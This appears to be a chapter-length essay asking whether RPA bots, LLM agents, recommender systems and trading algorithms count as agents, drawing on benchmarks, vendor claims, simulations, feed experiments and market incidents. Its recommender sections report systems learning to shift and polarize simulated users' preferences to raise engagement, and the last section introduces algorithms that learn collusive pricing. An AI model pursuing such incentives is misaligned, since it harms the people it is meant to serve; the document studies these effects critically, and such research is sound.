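*On the Evaluation of Intelligent Process Automation* (2020) quotes IEEE's separate definition of "intelligent process automation". This definition adds logic that uses experience to work out the context, which is expected to be dynamic. Software that changed its steps in the light of experience might pass the adaptation test without help. In 2020, though, this was mostly an aspiration. Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella (2020), in *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers*, found that the RPA tools of the time relied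 on predefined rules and manual configuration by expert users rather than on AI.

### From "robot" to "agentic automation"

The name "software robot" refers more to whose work the software does than to how it works. One early definition in Wewerka and Reichert's review describes configuring a "robot" to do work that people used to do. Other writers preferred "virtual assistant", and a 2014 publication used "Information Technology Process Automation". IEEE dates the technology itself to around 2010.

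Vendors were soon making large claims for RPA. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 2755 standards to bring clarity and objective guidance* describes hundreds of startups making "remarkable claims" and a "buyer-beware environment". The association's 2017 guide was meant to help by giving everyone the same terms, but its introduction credits the newer technologies with reasoning and decision making. Two of the main RPA vendors, Automation Anywhere and Blue Prism, were on the committee that voted on the guide. Three years later, Agostinelli and colleagues found little AI in the tools they looked at.

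The word "agentic" came from researchers as well as marketers. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) proposed "agentic process automation" as a name for having a language model build a workflow from a person's instructions. This was a real change from RPA, because a person no longer had to design each workflow by hand.

UiPath now uses the phrase "agentic automation" for a platform that combines agents, robots and people. It says the agents plan their steps and make decisions, while the robots "bring stability, compliance, and precision". This description distinguishes scripted robots from agents, but a customer who buys "agentic automation" could still end up with a process in which scripts carry out most of the steps.

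What the language model in a product decides is therefore worth checking. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established automation platforms have added blocks that call a language-model agent. A developer drags such a block into a workflow, where it might draft a reply to a customer, summarize a message or pass it to the right employee.

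In our invoice process, a block like this could read the total from a badly scanned PDF. The model would supply one number, and the script would control what happened next. If the block instead sorted invoices into "pay" and "query", the model would choose between two routes, both laid out by the developer. If the company gave a model the invoices, access to the accounting program and an instruction to enter them all, the model would choose each click and might try another way if the first one failed. Vendors can call all three products agentic, but the model chooses the steps only in the last.

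In June 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) accused many vendors of "agent washing", or rebranding existing products, such as RPA, AI assistants and chatbots, that had no substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real".

That number is hard to use because Gartner doesn't name the 130 vendors in its announcement, explain how it counted them or say what a vendor has to offer to be real. Gartner did poll 3,412 webinar attendees, but it asked how much their organizations had invested in agentic AI, so the poll can't support the estimate. The figure is best treated as an analyst's judgement that most products on sale didn't deserve the label. RPA vendors had an obvious reason to adopt the label, so I find the general complaint believable even without the count.

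Gartner was also using a much stricter standard than the feedback test. Its analyst said that most agentic products offered little value because the models of the time lacked the maturity and agency to achieve complex business goals on their own. A bot that polls a queue could pass the feedback test and still be a clear case of agent washing. Its vendor could truthfully call it an agent in Franklin and Graesser's 1996 sense, but a buyer who took the word to mean that the product works out its own steps would be misled.

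Gartner's later figures don't show how common the practice is. In August 2025, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Without an agreed definition of an agent, vendors could reach that figure partly by renaming existing products. In an October 2025 Gartner survey, 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using vendors' agents said that these fell short of the promised performance. But performance doesn't show whether a product is a real agent or a relabelled script, since either can work well or disappoint its buyers. Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares 'agentic AI' the next step function* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Gartner was more enthusiastic about the technology itself.

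### Scripts and language models on the same tasks

Průcha and colleagues compared how well a UiPath bot and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did the same three office tasks. Claude operated a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. One task used the form with moving fields. Another was to watch a made-up share price and report when it fell below $70. The third was to copy details from four invoices, in two different layouts, into a file.

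| Task | Set-up time, script | Set-up time, agent | Average run, script | Average run, agent | Successful runs, script | Successful runs, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form with moving fields | 40 min | – | 140 s | – | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| Share-price alert | 38 min | 10 min | 54 s | 110 s | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Four invoices | 240 min | 15 min | 20 s | 203 s | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The script was about ten times as fast on the invoices and never failed. The agent sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, which usually made the run fail. The differences in speed were statistically significant, but with only ten runs each, even the gap between ten successes and six was not (p ≈ 0.09).

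The agent's advantage was in set-up time. This is the study's weakest measurement, because one developer built each automation once and lost about an hour on the invoice script to a formatting mistake. Still, the invoice script took 225 minutes longer to set up than the agent. If a developer costs $40 an hour, that difference comes to $150, enough for more than 500 agent runs at about $0.28 each. This estimate leaves out the cost of dealing with failed runs, but it supports Průcha and colleagues' suggestion that agents could suit small jobs that a company doesn't do very often.

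The agent in this experiment had less freedom than the name suggests. The researchers began with simple requests, but the software kept hanging, so they switched to complete step-by-step instructions. For the share-price task, they told the model to open the browser, go to a certain address, click Select, choose the company and report when the price dropped. These instructions were close to a script in English, but the model still had to work out how to carry out each step on the screen, whereas the UiPath developer had to specify this in advance.

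Schulz and colleagues compared their scripted bot with an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, one of Google's smaller models, on real work using the laboratory website. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. Each report cost about 3 cents with the script and 19 cents with the agent.

Over the two rounds, the script collected all 142 expected reports and 5 wrong documents. The agent missed 5 reports and collected 11 wrong documents. It missed all five in the first round, so its results for the same patients were different a week later. Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems downloaded every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five misses.

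This agent also relied on a good deal of fixed code. The researchers gave it the same date and keyword filters as the script, and a ready-made tool for saving each report. They told it not to try extracting reports any other way, because the model's own method was slow and expensive. The experiment therefore compares a script with a mixture of script and model.

Both studies suggest that a script is the better choice for a routine task on a screen that doesn't change. They are a poor guide to the current gap between scripts and agents, because each tested one model and stronger ones have come out since. They also provide little evidence about changed screens, where agents are supposed to have the advantage. The laboratory's website kept the same layout throughout. On the form with moving fields, the agent found the right fields, but its software hung before it could finish, and the researchers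 ran that task only once.

Even a successful run on that form wouldn't have shown that the agent passes the adaptation test, because the fields had moved but typing into each one had the same effect as before. A proper trial would make the Submit button save a draft instead of submitting the form, give the agent some way to discover this, and see whether it looked for another way to get the invoices paid.

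## Are recommender systems agents?

An RPA developer decides in advance what a bot will do at each step. Nobody could do this for a large recommender system, which may have millions of items to choose from and a different history for every user. Its developers instead pick a measure, such as clicks or watch time, and train the system to make choices that raise it. How much the system resembles an agent depends largely on how far into the future they count each choice's effects on that measure.

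Some recommenders use records of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to click each item now, then show the items with the highest estimates. Researchers call these systems myopic because they don't consider what happens after the click. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement also credits an item for what the user does afterwards, including with other items.

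### When it pays to change the user

Suppose a recommender can show one of two items at each step. The user clicks item A with probability 0.6 every time. They click item B with probability 0.5 the first time they see it, but seeing it changes them, and after that they click it with probability 0.9.

Over one step, A is better, with 0.6 expected clicks against 0.5 for B. Over three steps, showing A every time brings an expected 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 clicks, while showing B every time brings 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3. The click predictor therefore shows A, and a system that maximizes expected clicks over three steps shows B.

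Many reinforcement-learning systems also discount later rewards. They multiply the reward at the next step by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the reward at the step after that by γ², and so on. Over three steps, B wins if

0.5 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² > 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ²

which holds once γ is above about 0.26. Even a system that values the next click at little more than a quarter of a present one would choose B.

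In this calculation, the system only has to find that sequences starting with B collect more clicks. The calculation doesn't refer to changing anyone, and it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The totals would be the same whether B was a series of chess lessons that people enjoy more as they improve or gambling clips.

A click predictor can cause the same change by accident. If it shows B to a few users to gather data, those users will then click B with probability 0.9, and the predictor will correctly keep showing it to them. But it won't give up a click now in order to get more clicks later, as the system with the longer horizon does when it first shows B.

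### How YouTube trained a recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning recommender that Google was running on YouTube. Its state is a list of numbers that summarizes the user. A neural network updates these numbers using the user's watch history and details such as the device and the time. The network's input excludes recommendations that the user ignored, on the assumption that they did not affect the user.

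The recommender's actions are the videos it can recommend, which number in the millions. But it is only one of many programs that nominate videos, and a separate model ranks the nominations before anyone sees them.

The reward depends on what the user does, such as how long they watch, and a video that nobody clicks gets zero reward. The system adds up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to count effects well beyond a single click but too short to credit a video for changing what someone likes over several months.

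The training method, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely if a lot of reward followed it. For each recorded recommendation, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward that followed, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy recommends video a to a user in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

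YouTube can't train its recommender by trying out millions of bad recommendations on users, the way a board-game program can learn from millions of practice games. The system learns from logs instead, and most of these record the choices of earlier versions or of other recommenders. This biases the training, because a video's total reward can be high simply because it was shown often.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the bias with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy gives each item a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item (10 × 1) then gets the same probability as the worst (1 × 10), about 4.5%. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by π(a | s)/β(a | s), the new policy's probability of making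 the recommendation divided by the old system's. With the correction, the new policy settles on the best item.

They apply the correction only to the recommendation whose value the system is estimating, not to later ones. This keeps the estimates stable but makes some long-run strategies harder to find. Suppose that in the two-item example, the old system showed A 90% of the time whatever had happened before. In its logs, starting with A brings an average of 1.78 clicks over three steps. Starting with B brings 1.76, because users usually saw A afterwards, so the new system would favour A. If the old system had shown B 20% of the time, starting with B would average 1.82 clicks against 1.78 for A, and the new system would favour B. A system with a long horizon may never learn that changing users increases clicks, because its logs contain too few examples of it.

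YouTube also recommends a whole page of videos at a time. The ordinary correction tends to put nearly all the probability on the single best video, so Chen and colleagues added a multiplier, K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos the system draws and π is the probability it gives a particular video on each draw. The system then raises a good video's probability sharply while it is low, and stops once the video is likely to appear on the page anyway.

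They tested these changes on live traffic:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding some randomness to recommendations and training on the results | +0.07% | – |
| Correcting for the old system's choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for a whole page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The second change also nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos other than those the old system favoured. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the effects can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The tests also don't show how much looking ahead contributed, since both systems in each comparison used the same reward.

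This describes YouTube in about 2018, and the site may no longer work this way. It is harder to establish what the large platforms were running in 2025 and 2026. Crook notes in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that the measures these platforms train on are often proprietary. Research on the method has continued. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen and colleagues' system and describes a method that also learns from logs. The method extends the correction over several steps, which should make it easier to find strategies like showing B repeatedly. But we can't tell from a paper about a training method which feeds use it.

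### Simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive to change users is present if changing them would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn to do this given enough training and capacity, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it changes users in this way. In the two-item example, there is an incentive to show B, but it is hidden from the click predictor.

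One test of whether such incentives stay hidden is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it lowers the next move's score by a full point. A program that maximizes only its current score should always defect, and simple learning programs did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, although each copy was still learning only from its immediate reward. Copies that had cooperated earlier were scoring better, so selection favoured them. Even without this selection, a program using Q-learning, another myopic method, ended up cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.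 It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate when its earlier cooperation was raising its reward. Developers who set a horizon of one step may therefore still get a system that behaves as if it were looking further ahead.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, this training increased the drift only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier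 actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news simulation.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that could change its users in a more specific way. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Each right-wing article tended to make this user more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a limit of 0.75, and left-wing articles had the opposite effect on right-wing users, making them more likely to click right-wing ones. The recommender trained on five types of user with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end counted almost as much as one at the start.

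It learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now keener on. It did the reverse for right-wing users and didn't try to shift centrists, since it had no way to polarize them. It also used the strategy on types of user that weren't in its training.

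A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the strong left user to the limit. Each one gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article would, for a total loss of 2.4. Fifteen left-wing articles then get an extra 0.35 expected clicks each, for a total gain of 5.25.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder recommender that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It scored about as well, and they take this as a sign that a good score didn't require the learned strategy. This isn't entirely convincing, because about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender would also have polarized users somewhat.

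*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences could move either way around a circle. They all started in about the same place. At two other places on the circle, users chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The researchers measured engagement by the preferences users had at the time. They also judged the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

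| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement-learning system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by users' original standards. The myopic system also shifted preferences, though less. For the last row, Carroll and colleagues rewarded the system for doing well by all three standards. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

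They also say that they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive to change users, and that real settings may not all have this property. The same caution applies to the other two simulations, where the researchers wrote the rules by which recommendations changed people. The simulations show that a system can learn to change its users without being instructed to, if changing them is rewarded enough and is easy enough to discover. They don't show whether real people change in ways that meet these conditions. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

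### Experiments on real feeds

To show that a deployed system pursues an incentive to change users, researchers would need evidence that its choices change people, that the changes increase later engagement, and that it makes those choices because the changes increase engagement. Field experiments on social media mostly address whether the choices change people.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims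 that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded people also left political attitudes unchanged.

However, switching an algorithm off may be a poor way to detect what it has already done. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching the algorithm both on and off. In 2023, X users in the United States were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6%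 of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

The accounts that people followed help to explain this. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led some users to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, according to the University of St.Gallen's summary. If something similar happened on Facebook and Instagram, the 2020 experiments could have missed it, because their participants had already been using the algorithm. This is only a possible explanation, since the platforms and periods also differ. The X experiment found no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties in either direction.

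In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that the order of a feed can change how people feel about the other party. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down for some people and up for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with the first ranging from 0.15 to 4.06. Because the researchers did the reordering, the experiment doesn't show that X's own algorithm has this effect.

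This experiment also provides some evidence on whether such changes increase engagement. The reordering had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Showing more politics would therefore help a system maximize engagement, but making people hostile would not obviously help. The study may have been too small and too short to detect modest effects, especially ones that take months to build up.

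Neither experiment on X shows why the algorithm promotes what it does. It could have changed people's opinions just by showing them posts they were likely to click, as a click predictor would. Better evidence that a recommender had learned to change people would be a feed that regularly showed them posts they were unlikely to click immediately, where those posts made them engage more with later ones. The system would also have to stop doing this if it were retrained on users whom the posts didn't affect. Until someone finds this, we have good evidence that a deployed feed changed people, but only evidence from simulations that a recommender would learn to change them because doing so increases engagement.

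### Agents that people don't recognize

People can struggle to manage their use of a recommender whether or not it pursues such an incentive. Crook argues that part of the difficulty comes from an unusual combination of properties. He takes a video recommender that learns by reinforcement learning to maximize watch time and rates it on eight dimensions of agency:

| Dimension | Crook's rating |
|---|---|
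| Goal-directedness | high |
| Structural coherence (its parts work together) | high |
| Learning | fairly high |
| Flexibility | moderate to high |
| Autonomy (starting actions unprompted) | low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence (coordinating actions over time) | low to moderate |
| Reflexivity (reflecting on its own goals) | very low |
| Embodiment | very low |

Crook then distinguishes recognizing an agent from negotiating it, which means still achieving one's own goals while dealing with it. A runner who meets a growling dog recognizes an agent at once and may take another path. Psychological research suggests that people recognize agents largely by their bodies, self-started movement, persistence over time and pursuit of goals. A recommender has no body and doesn't move, so nothing alerts the user. But it learns, adjusts to each person and pursues its goal effectively, which makes it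 hard to negotiate. Crook suggests that people are less careful as a result, and that this could contribute to compulsive use of video and social media sites.

The argument also assumes that people would suffer less harm if they recognized the system as an agent. Crook calls this the most contentious part. He cites studies in which describing a system differently changed how people responded to it, but regards them as only suggestive. A direct test would be to tell some users that a system is choosing videos to keep them watching, and see whether they stop sooner. But they might stop because the warning mentions the company's motives, whether or not they came to think of the software as an agent.

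The main objection to calling a recommender an agent is that it acts only when prompted. Someone opens the app, the system supplies a list of videos, and it then does nothing until the next request. Crook agrees that the system works this way and lowers its scores for autonomy and temporal coherence as a result. He adds that it has no memory of its own that could make it the same individual over time.

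This objection is weaker than it looks. A person who opens YouTube asks for something to watch, but usually not for a particular video, so the system still has a great deal to decide. Its recommendations can also affect how often people prompt it. When Meta's users lost the algorithmic feed, they spent less time on the platforms, and X users who gained one were less likely to cut back than those who didn't. The system that Chen and colleagues describe also reads a record of each user's past viewing, which could count as its memory or as part of its environment, like an RPA bot's queue. The objection is right that the recommender takes no initiative in the ordinary sense. It can't contact someone who has deleted the app unless its developers also put it in charge of sending emails.

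### Applying the two tests

The feedback test doesn't require initiative. A recommender that reads users' histories passes it if we count users as part of the environment, but a program that showed everyone the same fixed list would fail. Each request may start a separate run of the recommender, but the stored history connects the runs. The accounts that X users began to follow could provide longer-lasting feedback, since an algorithm that uses them as input would be responding partly to its own earlier choices.

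The click predictor also passes, at least on Franklin and Graesser's causal reading. It probably fails on the stricter reading, which requires the effect on later input to serve the system's goal, because its goal is only to get the current click, whatever the user does afterwards. The recommender with a longer horizon passes because its goal includes later clicks, which its current choice makes more or less likely.

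A frozen recommender fails the adaptation test for the same reason as the frozen Go network. If B stopped changing users, it would go on introducing new users to B. The recommender passes if we count the training process as part of the system, which is a natural choice for a system like YouTube's. Chen and colleagues' system trained continuously during their live tests, on data less than a day old. Within days or weeks, its logs could contain evidence that B no longer led to extra clicks, and the software would adjust the policy without anyone redesigning it.

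A click predictor that retrains can also adapt, but to fewer kinds of change. If users suddenly found B dull, they would click on it less, and the retrained predictor would show it less. It wouldn't respond this way to a change in B's delayed effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a comparison that comes close to testing for this. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

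Taken literally, this would include the click predictor too. Users who happened to see B would come to like it, and the predictor would then show them B, which it wouldn't do if their tastes had stayed the same. It is fairer to compare what each system shows a user it hasn't yet influenced. By that comparison, a system that has learned the best policy over three steps has adapted to its power to change users, but the click predictor hasn't. The first system starts with B if B changes users, and with A if it doesn't, since B would then bring only 1.5 clicks, compared with 1.8 for A. The click predictor starts with A in either case.

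## Are trading algorithms agents?

YouTube's engineers chose what their recommender would maximize and left the choice of videos to training. Trading software varies more in how much its developers decide. People in finance use "algorithmic trading" both for programs that follow a plan as rigidly as an RPA script does and for programs that work out their own plan by trial and error.

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 75,000 futures contracts. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund uses an execution algorithm, which splits the order into many small ones. The simplest kind follows a fixed schedule, such as 250 contracts a minute for five hours. A volume-following algorithm sells a fixed share of whatever the market trades, so the amount it sells each minute depends on how much others trade. A market-making algorithm offers to buy and sell at the same time, and changes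 its prices as its holdings change. A trading algorithm trained by reinforcement learning learns its rule instead of following one its developers wrote.

In its simplest form, the scheduled algorithm responds only to the clock. Its sales may move the price, but it would sell the next 250 contracts at any price, so it is open loop, like the broken thermostat. If some of its orders can go unfilled, it must also count its sales, offer the unsold contracts again and stop at 75,000. The exchange's reports of completed sales are then an input that depends on its earlier orders and affects its later ones, much as an RPA bot's "done" marks affect which invoice it fetches next.

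### Selling 9% of the market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, with no news to explain it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

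*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report on the crash by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report's account begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an execution algorithm set to sell a volume equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, "without regard to price or time".

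If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, this algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. If volume doubled to 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, whatever had caused the increase. Its own sales counted toward the market's volume, so they could be part of the cause.

On their own, these sales would make little difference. If everyone else traded 10,000 contracts a minute, total volume would settle at 10,000 / 0.91, or about 10,990, and the algorithm would sell about 989 a minute. But the traders who bought its contracts could quickly sell them to each other. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands another k times within the minute. Then

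next minute's volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + k) × this minute's volume

With k = 5, volume would settle at about 21,700 and the algorithm would sell nearly 2,000 contracts a minute. With k above about 10, volume would grow every minute until the algorithm ran out of contracts or trading stopped.

Something like this may have happened. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that fast traders passed contracts around like a "hot potato", and that the resulting surge in volume sped up the 9% program and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. According to the joint report, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or about 2,700 a minute. If it was hitting its 9% target, total volume was around 30,000 a minute. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest intermediaries together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower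 market makers never more than 1,500. Two minutes of the program's sales would have been enough to bring both groups to about those maximums.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) reads the regulators' report as describing a positive feedback loop, in which selling led to more selling. A thermostat's feedback, by contrast, works against a change in temperature. HackerNoon's *how trading algorithms can trigger flash crashes* describes a simulation in which raising the seller's share of volume deepened the crash, at least within a certain range. The algorithm couldn't respond to the harm because price wasn't one of its inputs.

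### The dispute over the cause

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that it had disrupted the market. It said in a statement, carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had rallied while the firm was selling. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, also disputed the regulators' conclusion, according to Fortune (2016).

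US authorities later brought a case against Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose software placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The CFTC says his program modified these orders more than 81,000 times that day and that they made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. It also says his conduct contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

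Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because his orders were far from the current price and, in their data, such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They find the evidence consistent with the regulators' explanation that a huge sale in an already unsettled market caused it. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, suggest that the link between the E-mini and other markets also failed. Some traders normally profit from price gaps between the E-mini and similar investments elsewhere, which brings in buyers from other markets. If those traders stopped, the seller would have had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

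Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before an automatic five-second halt, while the price fell further. This fits the joint report but doesn't independently support it, because the report drew partly on an earlier version of their paper. Aldrich and colleagues provide stronger support because they analysed the whole order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They caution that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the algorithms that were trading.

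The evidence therefore favours the large sale over the spoofing as the cause of the damage, but doesn't show how much the 9% rule contributed. A fixed schedule that sold just as fast might have done as much damage. This hardly matters for the feedback test, because even if Waddell & Reed was right that its trades weren't disruptive, they still added to the volume that its algorithm read a minute later, unless the programmers had subtracted them.

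### Knight Capital's missing count

On 1 August 2012, an execution program at the US broker Knight Capital failed to keep count of its trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares Power Peg had traded and stopped the function once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter earlier in the router's code and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

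In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused the flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician didn't copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the orders as complete but didn't send this information to the router.

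The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. It eventually lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg started running on those too.

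With its counter, Power Peg would have passed the feedback test in the same way as a scheduled algorithm that counts its sales. Once the fault left it without the counter, its trades no longer affected whether it sent more orders, so it lost the feedback that had made it stop. This made it less like an agent and much more dangerous. It may have kept some other feedback loop, since the SEC order doesn't describe how it chose prices.

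The program's speed and access to the exchanges explain the losses better. An RPA bot that failed to mark invoices as done would make the same kind of mistake, but far more slowly. Knight also had no automatic cut-off. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when it was exceeded. A working cut-off would have limited the damage whether or not the program was an agent. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on controlling the risks of market access (SEC, 2013).

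### Prices that follow holdings

A market maker earns money by buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. Its main risk is accumulating a large holding just before the price moves against it, so many market makers adjust their prices to bring their holdings back towards zero.

Suppose a program estimates that an E-mini futures contract is worth 1,100 points. It offers to buy at 1,099.75 and to sell at 1,100.25, and lowers both prices by 0.25 for every 100 contracts it holds. Once it holds 200, it offers to buy at 1,099.25 and to sell at 1,099.75. Other traders now have less reason to sell to it and more reason to buy from it, so its holdings should fall. The program regulates its holdings around a target of zero, much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature around its setting.

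Kirilenko and colleagues used this behaviour to pick out intermediaries from more than 15,000 accounts, looking for those that traded regularly but held little during the day or at its end. They classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders, which accounted for about a third of all trading on the days before the crash. Both this group's holdings and those of the slower intermediaries tended to return to their usual level. When a group held more contracts, it tended to reduce its holdings in the following second.

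During the crash, the relationship between holdings and prices stayed the same for the fastest traders but changed for the slower ones. The fast traders may have run fixed programs while the slower ones adapted, but a fixed program can also behave differently when its inputs are extreme, and a person may have taken over from some of the slower programs. The records show which account made each trade, but not whether software or a person chose it. People were making markets long before computers did. According to Kyle, these human market makers and high-frequency traders both hold positions briefly, try to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, and trade quickly to get out of bad positions.

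### Learning to keep prices high

The programs so far all follow rules that people wrote. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that learn their own rules, in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products. Each firm sets its price with Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much long-run profit to expect from each price in each situation. A round works as follows:

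1. Each algorithm looks up the two prices from the previous round. It then picks one of 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level.
2. The simulated customers buy, and each algorithm receives its firm's profit as its reward. It has no information about how demand works and can't communicate with its rival.
3. It updates one entry in its table: new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × the best value available in the next situation). In the main example α, the learning rate, is 0.15, and δ, the discount factor, is 0.95.
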